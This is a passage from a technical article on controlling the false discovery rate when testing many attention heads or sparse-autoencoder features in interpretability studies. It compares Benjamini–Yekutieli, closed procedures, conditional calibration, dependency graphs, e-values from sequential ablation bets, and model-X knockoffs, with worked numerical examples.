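Some joint distributions reach the bound. In one example, all nulls are true and, for each k from 1 to m, there is probability α/k that k randomly chosen components have p-values in the k-th interval and all the others have p-values above α. Otherwise, all p-values are above α. Any given component lands in the k-th interval with probability (α/k) · (k/m) = α/m, so its p-value is valid. BH rejects at least one null with probability αhₘ. For 144 heads at α = 0.05, it makes exactly one false report in 5% of repetitions, exactly two in 2.5%, exactly three in 1.7%, and so on, so 28% of repetitions contain at least one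 false report.

Shared prompt difficulty would not produce this distribution, in which the number of small p-values always matches their size exactly. In *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, Lyu and Wang (2026) studied how much of BY's correction factor hₘ normal test statistics can require. With exactly one true null, the FDR of BH can reach αhₘ/m, but this is only 0.002 for 144 heads at α = 0.05. If the statistic of every true null is either Z or −Z for one shared normal variable Z, the FDR stays below 1.135α for any number of tests and any α below 1/2. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* gives the worst known one-sided normal case at α = 0.05, where the FDR is 1.62α. For 144 heads, BY divides α by 5.6, much more than any known normal example requires.

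### BY against Bonferroni and Holm

| Number of tests | hₘ | Level at which BY runs BH (α = 0.05) | Shortest list for which BY's cut-off exceeds Bonferroni's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.0171 | 3 |
| 144 (heads of GPT-2 small) | 5.6 | 0.0090 | 6 |
| 512 | 6.8 | 0.0073 | 7 |
| 24,576 | 10.7 | 0.0047 | 11 |
| 32,768 | 11.0 | 0.0046 | 11 |

For the ten heads in the earlier example, BY's thresholds are multiples of 0.0017. Head 1 passes with a p-value of 0.0008. Head 2 fails because its p-value of 0.0040 exceeds its threshold of 0.0034, and all the later heads fail too. BY therefore rejects one hypothesis, while Bonferroni, with its cut-off of 0.005, rejects two.

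BY's cut-off with R rejections is αR/(m·hₘ), which is above Bonferroni's α/m only if R is greater than hₘ. Bonferroni and Holm also control the FDR under any dependence, because the FDR is never larger than the FWER, so a researcher who expects a circuit of four heads among 144 gains nothing from BY. BY does better when there are many real effects. For a list of 146 features out of 24,576, the length that Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported, its cut-off is 13.7 times Bonferroni's.

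Holm can also reject more hypotheses than BY when almost every component has an effect, because its thresholds rise to α while BY's never exceed α/hₘ. For 144 heads, Holm's threshold is higher than BY's only for the five smallest and five largest p-values.

The researcher has to choose the procedure before seeing the p-values. Running two procedures at level α and then picking the longer list of discoveries guarantees only a false discovery rate of at most 2α, because the false discovery proportion of the longer list is at most the sum of the two lists' proportions. Running each procedure at α/2 lowers this bound to α.

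### Choosing the length of the list in advance

Fithian and Lei describe a family of procedures, due to Blanchard and Roquain, that includes both Bonferroni and BY. In the simplest procedure, the researcher picks a number r before the study. If at least r components have p-values of at most αr/m, the researcher reports all of them, and otherwise reports nothing. On average, at most m₀αr/m true nulls fall below this cut-off under any dependence. Every nonempty report contains at least r components, so the FDR is at most αm₀/m, without the factor hₘ.

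Setting r = 1 gives Bonferroni. With r = 5, the cut-off for the ten heads is 0.025 and exactly five p-values are below it, so under any dependence the researcher can report the same five heads that BH reports. With r = 6, the cut-off is 0.030, but only five p-values are below it, so the researcher reports nothing.

A researcher who is unsure of r can give each value a weight ν(r), with weights that add up to 1, and use step-up thresholds

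(α/m) · (1·ν(1) + 2·ν(2) + ... + k·ν(k))

for the k-th smallest p-value. BY uses weights proportional to 1/r, so hₘ is the cost of allowing for every possible length. Putting half of the weight on r = 1 and spreading the other half as BY does would reject heads 1 and 2 in the example.

### Closed BY

Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, showed how to improve BY without weakening its guarantee. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, gave a later version, which works like closed BH but with a different e_S. For a set S with s members,

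α·e_S = Σᵢ 1/kᵢ,

where i runs over S and kᵢ is the smallest k from 1 to s for which pᵢ ≤ αk/(s·hₛ). If no such k exists, component i adds 0. As in closed BH, the share of a reported list that belongs to S must be at most α·e_S for every nonempty S.

The calculation behind the BY factor also explains why this works. If S is the set of true nulls, each pᵢ falls in each interval of width α/(s·hₛ) with probability at most about that width, so it contributes at most α/s on average. The s contributions add up to at most α, which bounds the average FDP. (A nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, such as e_S, is called an e-value.) When S is small, this improves on BY by using s and hₛ in place of m and hₘ.

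Closed BY never rejects fewer hypotheses than BY. The table gives the number of rejections at α = 0.05 for the datasets on which Goeman compared BH and closed BH.

| Dataset | Hypotheses | BY | Closed BY | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APSAC | 15 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| NAEP | 34 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Example from R's p.adjust | 50 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Example from R's fdrtool | 4,289 | 129 | 145 | 767 |
| Van de Vijver | 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 |
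| Golub | 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 |

In the three large datasets, closed BY rejects 5 to 12% more hypotheses than BY, but still only about a fifth to a half as many as BH. The gain can be much larger in special cases. Xu and colleagues describe sets of p-values, all slightly above their BY thresholds, for which BY rejects nothing and closed BY rejects everything.

For the ten heads, closed BY rejects heads 1 and 2, as Bonferroni does. It also lets the researcher choose, after seeing the data, any list that meets its condition. Here the researcher could report both heads or only head 1, but not only head 2. A researcher can therefore report only the features that are easy to interpret, as long as that shorter list meets the condition.

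### Conditional calibration

BY allows for every possible joint distribution, including ones a researcher can rule out. Fithian and Lei use a known correlation matrix to give each component its own BH level, chosen so that the component adds at most α/m to the FDR if it has no effect. For normal test statistics Tᵢ with correlations rᵢⱼ, the method works as follows.

1. For component i, compute the remainder Tⱼ − rᵢⱼTᵢ for every other component j. Together, these remainders are independent of Tᵢ.
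2. Hold the remainders fixed and let Tᵢ vary over the values t that it could take under the null hypothesis. The statistic of component j becomes its remainder plus rᵢⱼt. The remainders already include the real effects of the other components, so the researcher does not need to know those effects.
3. Rerun BH for each t. Find the highest level cᵢ at which the average of 1{BH at level cᵢ rejects i}/R̂ᵢ is at most α/m. R̂ᵢ is an estimate of the final number of rejections, such as the number that BH rejects at level α, counting i.
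4. Reject i if BH at level cᵢ rejects it on the actual data.
5. If the resulting list is shorter than R̂ᵢ for some rejected i, draw a uniform random number uᵢ for each rejected component. Find the largest r for which at least r components have uᵢ ≤ r/R̂ᵢ, and keep only those components.

In the earlier example, head 1 has no effect and its statistic is T, while head 2 has the statistic 3.605 − T. With BH at level 0.05, head 1 adds 0.0375 to the FDR, which exceeds its allowance of 0.025. The correlation is −1, so the remainder for head 1 is the sum of the two statistics, 3.605. Rerunning BH for every value of T gives a calibrated level of about 0.0407. At this level, BH rejects head 1 alone if T is at least 2.05, which has probability 0.0203, and rejects both heads if T is between 1.74 and 1.86, which has probability 0.0094. Head 1 now adds 0.0203 + 0.0094/2, or 0.025, to the FDR.

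If R̂ᵢ is the number of rejections BY would make, counting i, the random step is never needed and the list always includes everything BY rejects. Fithian and Lei simulated 1,000 normal statistics, ten of them with real effects, with correlations that either faded with distance or existed only within blocks of 20. They ran this version twice, using the length of the first list as R̂ᵢ in the second run. The two-run procedure found about as many real effects as BH in both one-sided and two-sided tests, and unlike BH, it is proven to control the false discovery rate in the two-sided case.

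In the worst case, the computation grows with the cube of the number of tests, which is not a problem for 144 heads. Fithian and Lei handled a million tests in a few minutes, but the correlations between their tests faded quickly. Features that all correlate with one another would take much longer.

Sarkar (2023), in *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing*, proved that a BH-type procedure using weighted test statistics controls the FDR for two-sided tests. The procedure also requires the correlation structure to be known in advance.

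### Dependency graphs

*Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2025) presents a method that requires less information than a correlation matrix. The researcher draws a graph with one node for each test. Each p-value must be independent of all the p-values it shares no edge with, but connected p-values may depend on each other in any way.

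The basic procedure, IndBH, uses a graph in which an edge joins two components whose p-values may be dependent. It rejects a component if the component belongs to some set C that has no edges between its members and in which every p-value is at most α|C|/m, where |C| is the size of C and m is the number of components tested. Because C cannot include a component's neighbours, the component's cut-off depends only on p-values that are independent of its own, so the proof of BH for independent tests still works. If the graph has no edges, IndBH is the same as BH. If every pair has an edge, C can contain only one component, and IndBH is the same as Bonferroni.

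Suppose the ten heads form five pairs that are independent of one another, with dependence only within each pair.

- If the pairs are 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 10, then heads 1 to 5 have no edges between them. All their p-values are at most 0.025, so IndBH rejects all five, like BH.
- If the pairs are 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and 9 and 10, no suitable set has more than one member. IndBH rejects only heads 1 and 2.

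A refined version sets the p-values of a head's neighbours to 1, counts the heads that IndBH then rejects, and adds the head itself. In the second case, the count for head 3 is three and its cut-off is 0.015, so the refined version rejects head 3 too.

Nguyen and Fithian applied a further refinement to about 140,000 genetic variants that a study had tested for association with schizophrenia, and it kept most of BH's rejections. They connected two variants in the graph if the variants were on the same chromosome and had a squared correlation above 0.2. They therefore treated variants with correlations of up to about 0.45 as independent, an approximation that the theorem does not cover.

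### A graph for transformer components

Genetic variants on different chromosomes are independent, or nearly so, for biological reasons. There is no similar reason to expect independence among the heads of a transformer, which share the residual stream and usually the prompts. The only dependency graph that is certain to be correct connects every pair, and with that graph IndBH has no advantage over Bonferroni. A small estimated correlation does not justify leaving out an edge, because the true correlation may not be exactly zero.

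For one-sided normal tests, however, Nguyen and Fithian show that the graph needs edges only between negatively correlated pairs. In the one-factor model, the graph then connects every head with a positive weight to every head with a negative weight. IndBH amounts to running BH separately on the two groups, with thresholds still based on all m tests, and combining the rejections. If heads 1 to 5 of the example all have weights of the same sign, IndBH rejects all five. If the odd-numbered heads have positive weights and the even-numbered heads have negative weights, it rejects only heads 1 and 2.

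This gives a valid procedure where BH has no guarantee, and it requires only the signs of the weights, which the researcher could get from separate prompts. But the one-factor model has to be right. With several factors, the negative correlations may not divide the heads into two groups, and the proof fails if an edge is missing.

A researcher can also design the study so that some tests are independent. For example, they could divide the 144 heads into 12 groups of 12 and test each group on its own 100 prompts, so that the graph has edges only within groups. This requires 1,200 independent prompts, but the same number of ablated runs as testing all the heads on the same 100 prompts, and each head's effect still comes from comparing the same prompt with and without ablation. A set without edges can contain at most one head from each group, so the cut-off for basic IndBH is at most 12α/144,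 or 0.0042 at α = 0.05. BY would need at least 67 rejections for its cut-off to exceed this.

### Estimated correlations

Conditional calibration assumes a known correlation matrix, but an interpretability researcher has to estimate one. The method uses the correlation rᵢⱼ to calculate how the test statistic Tⱼ changes when Tᵢ moves, so an error in rᵢⱼ produces an error in Tⱼ. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 0.1 in rᵢⱼ, moving Tᵢ by 3 typically puts Tⱼ off by 0.3. With 10,000 prompts, the error is about 0.03.

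Large samples are easiest to obtain for tests that relate SAE features to a label. If neither of two features is related to the label, the covariance of their test statistics is the correlation rᵢⱼ of their activations. When half of the prompts have the label +1 and half −1, this still holds if only feature i is unrelated to the label, because Y² = 1 and E[XᵢY] = 0. The first step of conditional calibration uses only these covariances, which researchers can estimate from as many unlabelled prompts of the same kind as they can collect. Levinson's 209 million pairs show that computing them for a whole SAE is feasible. The calibration is still approximate because it also assumes the test statistics are close to normal far into the tails.

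Correlations between ablation effects have no such shortcut. Each additional prompt takes 145 runs of GPT-2 small, one unmodified and 144 with a different head removed each time. 10,000 prompts therefore take 1.45 million runs, which is practical for a small model but not for a large one.

Evidence from other methods that use estimated matrices is mixed. *False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) compared several procedures with known and estimated matrices in simulations and found similar results. However, FDR control was sometimes less accurate with estimates, even though the simulations used an estimator suited to each correlation structure. *False Discovery Rate Control via Debiased Lasso* (2018) proves a result for regression with an estimated matrix. The result holds only as the sample grows and if the inverse of the covariance matrix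 has few nonzero entries. A factor that affects every component makes nearly all of those entries nonzero, so the result would not cover a study in which prompt difficulty influences every head.

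## E-values and sequential ablation tests

BY and conditional calibration both start from p-values. A researcher can instead use e-values, which allow FDR control without a correction for dependence or a correlation matrix. An e-value, as in closed BY, is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, a true null has an e-value of 1/α or more with probability at most α, so a single test that rejects at or above 1/α has a false-positive rate of at most α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

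### The e-BH procedure

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2021) adapts BH to e-values. Given m e-values, the adapted procedure, e-BH, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kα). It rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The proof that e-BH controls the FDR is short. If e-BH rejects R hypotheses, each of their e-values is at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αEᵢ/m for every rejected hypothesis i. Each false rejection adds 1/R to the FDP. Therefore

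FDP ≤ (α/m) · Σᵢ Eᵢ,

where i runs over the m₀ true nulls. Each Eᵢ has an expected value of at most 1, and expected values add up under any dependence, so FDR ≤ αm₀/m.

As Xu and colleagues point out, BH is e-BH applied to numbers that equal m/(αR) for the hypotheses BH rejects and 0 for the others. Under PRDS, these numbers have expected values of at most 1 for true nulls. Without PRDS, their expected values may exceed 1 because R depends on all the p-values. With e-BH, the researcher computes each e-value from one component's data, so the other components cannot affect its expected value.

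The thresholds are high and grow with the number of components tested. For ten heads at α = 0.05, making k rejections requires the k-th largest e-value to be at least 200/k. A single rejection therefore requires an e-value of at least 200, while five rejections require five e-values of at least 40. At the same α, a single rejection requires an e-value of at least 2,880 among 144 heads and 491,520 among 24,576 features.

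Converting existing p-values into e-values rarely helps. The reciprocal 1/p is not an e-value, because its expected value is infinite when p is uniform. One valid conversion is 1/√p − 1. For the ten heads in the earlier example, it gives e-values of 34.4, 14.8, 8.5 and smaller, and e-BH rejects nothing. BY is equivalent to e-BH with a conversion that better fits the e-BH thresholds, and it rejects one head. e-BH is more useful when the researcher can build e-values directly from the data.

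### Closed e-BH

Xu and colleagues improved e-BH in the same way as BY, but they set e_S to the average of the e-values in S. For every nonempty set S, the share of a reported list that belongs to S must be at most α times this average. An average of e-values is an e-value under any dependence, so the FDR is again at most α.

Every list that e-BH reports meets this condition. If S contains v of the R reported components, the e-values of those v components sum to at least vm/(αR). The average e-value over S, multiplied by α, is then at least (m/|S|) · (v/R), which is at least v/R because |S| ≤ m. Closed e-BH therefore never rejects fewer hypotheses than e-BH.

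Closed e-BH can reject many more hypotheses than e-BH. Suppose ten heads have e-values that fall in steps of 4 from 38 to 2. At α = 0.05, e-BH rejects none of them, because it needs the kth largest e-value to be at least 200/k for some k, and none is large enough. The fifth largest, for example, is 22, and it would have to be 40. Closed e-BH rejects all ten, because for every subset of s heads, α times the average e-value is at least s/10, the subset's share of the ten heads. The s smallest e-values have an average of 2s, so they meet this requirement exactly, and any other s heads have at least as high an average.

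Both procedures can reject a hypothesis only if the e-values add up to at least m/α, which is 200 here. The ten e-values in this example add up to exactly 200, so if the last one were 1 instead of 2, closed e-BH would reject nothing. Closed e-BH can reject hypotheses under more distributions of that total than e-BH can.

### An e-value from ablation effects

A researcher can build an e-value for one head by betting against its null hypothesis. The method needs a bounded effect, so let D be the drop in the probability of the correct answer when the head is removed. D lies between −1 and 1, whereas the drop in log-probability is unbounded. The null hypothesis is that the average of D is at most zero.

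The researcher starts with a capital of 1. Before each prompt, they choose a stake λ between 0 and 1, and after measuring D they multiply the capital by 1 + λD. If the prompts are independent and the null is true, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, even if the stake depends on earlier results. The expected capital therefore never exceeds 1, and the capital is an e-value. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops this construction, in which the capital is the wealth of a gambler whose game is fair or unfavourable if the null is true. With a stake of 0.5, four invented prompts give the following:

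| Prompt | Drop D | Factor 1 + 0.5D | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.260 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.90 | 1.134 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.474 |

If a head has a real effect, its capital tends to grow exponentially with the number of prompts, so the number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. Suppose removing a head lowers the probability by 0.3 on two thirds of prompts and raises it by 0.3 on the rest, an average drop of 0.1. The table shows roughly how many prompts this head needs to pass e-BH alone.

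| Number of tests | e-value needed | Prompts at stake 0.5 | Prompts at stake 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 136 | 95 |
| 144 | 2,880 | 204 | 142 |
| 24,576 | 491,520 | 336 | 234 |

An ordinary one-sided test with a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads would detect the same head about half the time with 92 prompts, and Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence. Even if ten such heads pass together, which lowers the e-BH threshold to 288, each still needs about 101 prompts at stake 1. Betting therefore does not save prompts in a study of fixed size. But the e-value is exactly valid in small samples, without a normal approximation, and it lets the researcher decide when to stop as the results come in.

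A stake that is too large can shrink the capital even when the effect is real. If removing the head lowers the probability on only 55% of prompts, the average drop is 0.03, and the capital tends to shrink at stake 1. The best constant stake in this case is about a third. Researchers usually do not know the best stake beforehand, so practical methods adjust it after each prompt.

### How the prompts must arrive

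The bet is fair only if, under the null hypothesis, the next effect has an expected value of at most zero given all earlier results. This holds for independent prompts but not for a run of prompts from one template.

An attention head might help by 0.3 on every prompt from one template and harm by 0.3 on every prompt from another. If a study is equally likely to use either template, the average effect is zero and the null is true. If the study tests 20 prompts from only one of them at stake 0.5, the capital ends at 1.15²⁰ (about 16.4) or 0.85²⁰ (about 0.04). Its expected value is 8.2, but a valid e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null. Wang and Ramdas show that the FDR bound increases in proportion to this expected value, so if every null had an expected value of 8.2, the bound at α = 0.05 would be 0.41. e-BH therefore tolerates any dependence between components but, like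 the other procedures, gives no protection against dependence between prompts.

The remedy is to bet once per template, on the average effect over its prompts. This limits what a small study can find. Each bet can at most double the capital, so ten templates cannot raise it above 1,024, but detecting a single head among 144 requires 2,880. With a stake of 1 and a drop of 0.3 on every template, reaching 2,880 would take 31 templates.

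Wang and Ramdas note that averaging, unlike multiplying, gives a valid e-value even when the observations depend on one another. The average of the factors 1 + λD has an expected value of at most 1 if each prompt has an average effect of at most zero. But this average cannot exceed 2, so it is of no use here.

### Stopping early with many heads

Capital remains an e-value even if the researcher decides when to stop based on the results. But when testing many heads, each bet must be fair given the results so far for all heads. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) distinguishes this condition from the weaker one that each bet be fair given only its own head's results. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) also requires a shared history.

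Suppose a researcher tests head 1 on 100 prompts and then starts testing head 2 on the same prompts in the same order. If the two heads' effects are correlated, the results for head 1 help predict which of the remaining prompts will lower head 2's capital. If the researcher stops just before those prompts, head 2's expected capital can exceed 1 even when head 2 is null. Testing every head on one prompt before moving to the next avoids this problem, provided the prompts are independent.

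Researchers can also choose which head to test next. Lin, Ma and colleagues proved in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) that e-BH controls the FDR at any stopping time if each new factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results and the choice just made. Researchers could meet this condition in an ablation study by drawing a fresh prompt for each choice, and could then use their remaining runs on heads that e-BH has not yet rejected. If they collect no more data on rejected heads, those heads stay rejected.

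### Confidence sequences for one intervention effect

Many interpretability claims concern the size of an effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses betting to estimate such effects. The method bets against every possible value μ of the average score, multiplying the capital for each μ by 1 + λ(Y − μ) after each test, where Y is the score on that test. It keeps the values of μ for which the capital is still below 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the capital for the true average ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The resulting sequence of intervals is called a confidence sequence, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of its intervals contain the true average, however many times the researcher checks the results. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only for a sample size set in advance.

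Asiaee applied the method to circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. Each test ran the model on a corrupted prompt but restored the circuit's activations from the original prompt. The score was the fraction of the model's original preference for the right name that the restoration recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1. The table compares betting confidence sequences with simpler ones based on Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding intervals depend only on the number of tests and the range of the scores, while betting intervals also narrow when the scores vary little.

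| Circuit | Tests to show at least 0.90, betting | Tests to show at least 0.90, Hoeffding | Tests to show at least 0.95, betting | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 | 0.964 |
| 7 heads | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 | 0.959 |
| 9 heads | 104 | 1,973 | 413 | 0.970 |
| 11 heads | 104 | 1,954 | 369 | 0.971 |
| 13 heads | 102 | 1,875 | 357 | 0.972 |

Across these tests and others on small image-recognition networks, betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with Hoeffding intervals. Hoeffding intervals are very cautious, and they contained the true value in all 500 simulated runs per setting, even when the nominal level allowed some misses. Betting intervals also kept their nominal level, including when Asiaee checked the results after every ten tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value.

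The guarantee applies only to the interventions the researcher specifies. Asiaee compared an image network with a reduced version of it while swapping activations between images. The two gave the same answer in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. A clipped recovery score cannot be negative, so a head that helps on half of the prompts and harms equally on the rest still has a positive average score. Testing the interventional null therefore requires a score that can be positive or negative, such as D.

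A confidence sequence also covers only one quantity, which the researcher must choose beforehand. If a researcher computes one for each of 144 heads at the 95% level, about seven may miss their true values. Asiaee suggests, among other options, a Bonferroni correction, which replaces δ with δ/144 and so raises the required capital from 20 to 2,880. e-BH requires the same capital for a single rejection, and less only when several heads pass. The correction moderately increases the number of tests needed. Asiaee's stakes are at most 1/2, so for the 13-head circuit the capital against a recovery of 0.90 grows by at most about 3.6% per test on average. Reaching 20 should therefore take at least 85 tests, and reaching 2,880 at least 225. Asiaee names FDR control with e-values as the next step.

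### Testing SAE features for necessity

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, combines sequential ablation tests with e-BH to test whether each SAE feature is causally necessary for a behaviour. The method builds up an e-value for each candidate feature from paired ablation runs, then uses e-BH to select which features to report. Enkhbayar had pointed out that interventions give evidence of a feature's importance but do not solve the multiple-testing problem when there are thousands of features.

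Khera first tried the method on a synthetic task where the necessary features were known. At α = 0.05, it made no false discoveries in ten runs with different random seeds, and it found features with larger causal effects more often. Ten runs are too few to measure a low error rate. If each run had a 26% chance of containing a false discovery, all ten would still be free of them about 5% of the time. The evidence for FDR control comes mainly from the e-BH theorem, which holds if the individual e-values are valid.

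Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and e-BH selected six. With 89 tests, the plain e-BH rule requires each of the six to have an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that match the structure of the task. This is encouraging, but it would be unremarkable if most of the other 83 candidates also had matching interpretations.

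Khera's abstract gives no rule for choosing the 89 candidates, and the guarantee depends on that rule. Correcting for 89 tests is right if Khera chose the candidates without using the test prompts, but if the choice used the same ablation results, the correction has to count every feature in the original pool. Wang and Ramdas show that e-BH remains valid after any such selection if it keeps the thresholds for the full pool. For an SAE with 24,576 features, six discoveries would then need e-values of at least 81,920 each.

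On the same data, the knockoff method, which uses synthetic copies of features as controls, reported no features with a Gaussian model of the activations. Knockoffs test the conditional null, while Khera's e-values test an interventional null. The two methods can therefore disagree even when both are correct, as in the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy.

Knockoffs are also at a disadvantage here because the number of discoveries is small. The version with proven FDR control selects either no features or at least 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. If Khera used that version, knockoffs could not have selected only six features, however strong the evidence for them. The result of six against none is therefore not a comparison of statistical power alone.

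## Knockoffs for correlated features

Unlike the procedures described so far, the knockoff method in Khera's comparison handles correlation by generating an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copy has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a wide enough margin. Candès and colleagues developed a general version, model-X knockoffs, which needs no p-values and allows any relationship between the features and the label. But the researcher must know the joint distribution of the features.

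Knockoffs test the conditional null hypothesis that a feature adds no information about the label once the other tested features are known. They require a label to predict, so they do not apply to a table of ablation effects.

### The exchange condition

Let X₁, ..., Xₚ be the activations of p features on one prompt and X̃₁, ..., X̃ₚ their copies. Valid copies satisfy two conditions:

1. Swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all 2p numbers unchanged.
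2. Given the real features, the copies are independent of the label. This holds if the researcher generates them without using the labels.

The exchange condition requires each copy to match its feature and to have the same correlations as that feature with the other features and their copies. If features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6, the copy of feature 1 must also have a correlation of 0.6 with feature 2 and with the copy of feature 2. Shuffling a feature's activations across prompts destroys these correlations, so a shuffled column is not a valid copy. The condition does not fix the correlation between a feature and its own copy, but a lower correlation makes the two easier to tell apart.

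For normally distributed features there is an exact construction. Suppose each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and let Σ be their correlation matrix. Given the row of activations X, the researcher draws the copies from a normal distribution with

mean X − XΣ⁻¹D and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries s₁, ..., sₚ. The correlation between feature j and its copy is 1 − sⱼ, so sⱼ is the spacing between them. With a single feature, the formula becomes (1 − s)X plus independent noise with variance 2s − s². A spacing of 1 gives pure noise, and a spacing of 0 gives an exact duplicate. With several features, the matrix 2Σ − D must have no negative eigenvalues, which limits how large the spacings can be.

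### Why the signs of null features are coin flips

The researcher next fits one model to all 2p columns. A common choice is the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. If bⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and b̃ⱼ that of its copy, the test statistic is

Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|.

Other importance measures, including those from random forests, also work as long as swapping a feature with its copy reverses the sign of its W and leaves the other statistics unchanged.

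Suppose feature j satisfies the conditional null. Swapping its column with its copy's column does not change the joint distribution of the columns and the labels, because the columns are exchangeable and the label does not depend on feature j given the others. But the swap flips the sign of Wⱼ, so the two signs are equally likely. The same argument works for any set of null features at once, so given the absolute values of all the statistics, the signs of the null ones are independent fair coin flips.

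This holds however strongly the features are correlated. Correlation can make the sizes of the statistics vary together, but the knockoff copies have the same correlations, so it cannot make a null statistic more likely to be positive than negative. Although an unlucky draw of prompts can make many null p-values small at once, it cannot make the null statistics W tend to be positive together.

The number of features with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate, on the high side, of how many null features have W at or above t. The *knockoff+* rule finds the smallest t for which

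(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ α

and reports every feature with W ≥ t. Take 14 invented features with the statistics 3.1, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, −1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and a target α of 0.2.

| Threshold t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
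| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 3 | 0.36 |

The smallest threshold that meets the target is 0.7, so knockoff+ reports ten features.

The threshold rule keeps the FDR at or below α for any sample size. Let V be the number of null features with W ≥ t and N the number with W ≤ −t. The rule ensures that the FDP is at most α · V/(1 + N). For a fixed t, if n null features have |W| ≥ t, then V is distributed as the number of heads in n fair coin flips, and N = n − V. The expected value of V/(1 + N) is therefore 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is below 1. A martingale argument extends the bound of 1 to the threshold selected from the data.

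### Near-duplicate features

Under the exchange condition, the copies of near-duplicate features must be almost identical to the originals. Features A and B from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.995. The copy of A must also have a correlation of 0.995 with B, so A and its copy must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with each other. The table shows the largest spacing possible for a pair of features when both have the same spacing.

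| Correlation between the two features | Largest spacing s | Correlation of each feature with its copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a spacing of 0, every W is 0 and the method reports neither feature. With a spacing of 0.01, distinguishing A from its copy takes a great deal of data, even though the answer depends on A alone. The FDR guarantee still holds, but the method has almost no power for this pair. This is partly due to the conditional null itself. Once B is known, only about 1% of A's variance remains, so any test of this null has little variation to use.

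The simplest construction, called *equicorrelated*, gives all features the same spacing, which is the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. One pair with a correlation of 0.995 therefore limits the spacing of every feature to 0.01, even those unrelated to the pair. Candès and colleagues met this problem in a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants. They grouped correlated variants into 71,145 clusters and kept one variant from each, so that no two kept variants had a correlation above 0.5. The equicorrelated construction still gave an average spacing of only 0.08. An approximate optimisation that chose a separate spacing for each variant raised the average to 0.57.

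### Enkhbayar's 129 sentiment features

In November 2025, Enkhbayar applied model-X knockoffs to SAE features, in what the paper presents as the first use of the method in interpretability. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset that labels each sentence as positive or negative. The study proceeded as follows:

1. Run Pythia-70M on the sentences and record the 32,768 SAE features of the residual stream after layer 3.
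2. Keep the 512 features with the highest average absolute activation.
3. Estimate the features' covariance matrix from the same sentences, add 0.002 to each diagonal entry for numerical stability, and draw equicorrelated Gaussian copies.
4. Fit a lasso logistic regression to the 1,024 columns and apply knockoff+ at a target FDR of 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed it.

| | Selected features | Other features |
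|---|---|---|
| Number | 129 | 383 |
| Average W | 0.363 | 0.011 |
| Standard deviation of W | 0.263 | 0.089 |
| Range of W | 0.158 to 1.553 | −0.445 to 0.157 |

These figures are consistent with each other. With 129 selected features, 1 plus the number of statistics at or below −0.158 can be at most 12.9, so there can be at most 11 such statistics. Unless some statistics are tied, there must be exactly 11. The statistic with the next smaller magnitude has to be negative, because a positive one would also have been selected. If only ten statistics were at or below −0.158, counting this one as well would still have satisfied the rule, so the threshold would have been lower. The five most negative values that Enkhbayar lists, from −0.445 to −0.297, are consistent with a count of 11.

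Keeping only the most active features does not bias the results towards sentiment, because that step does not use the labels. However, it changes the hypothesis to whether a feature adds information about sentiment beyond the other 511 kept features, rather than beyond all the others in the full set of 32,768. A feature may therefore be selected because it correlates with an informative feature that the filter removed.

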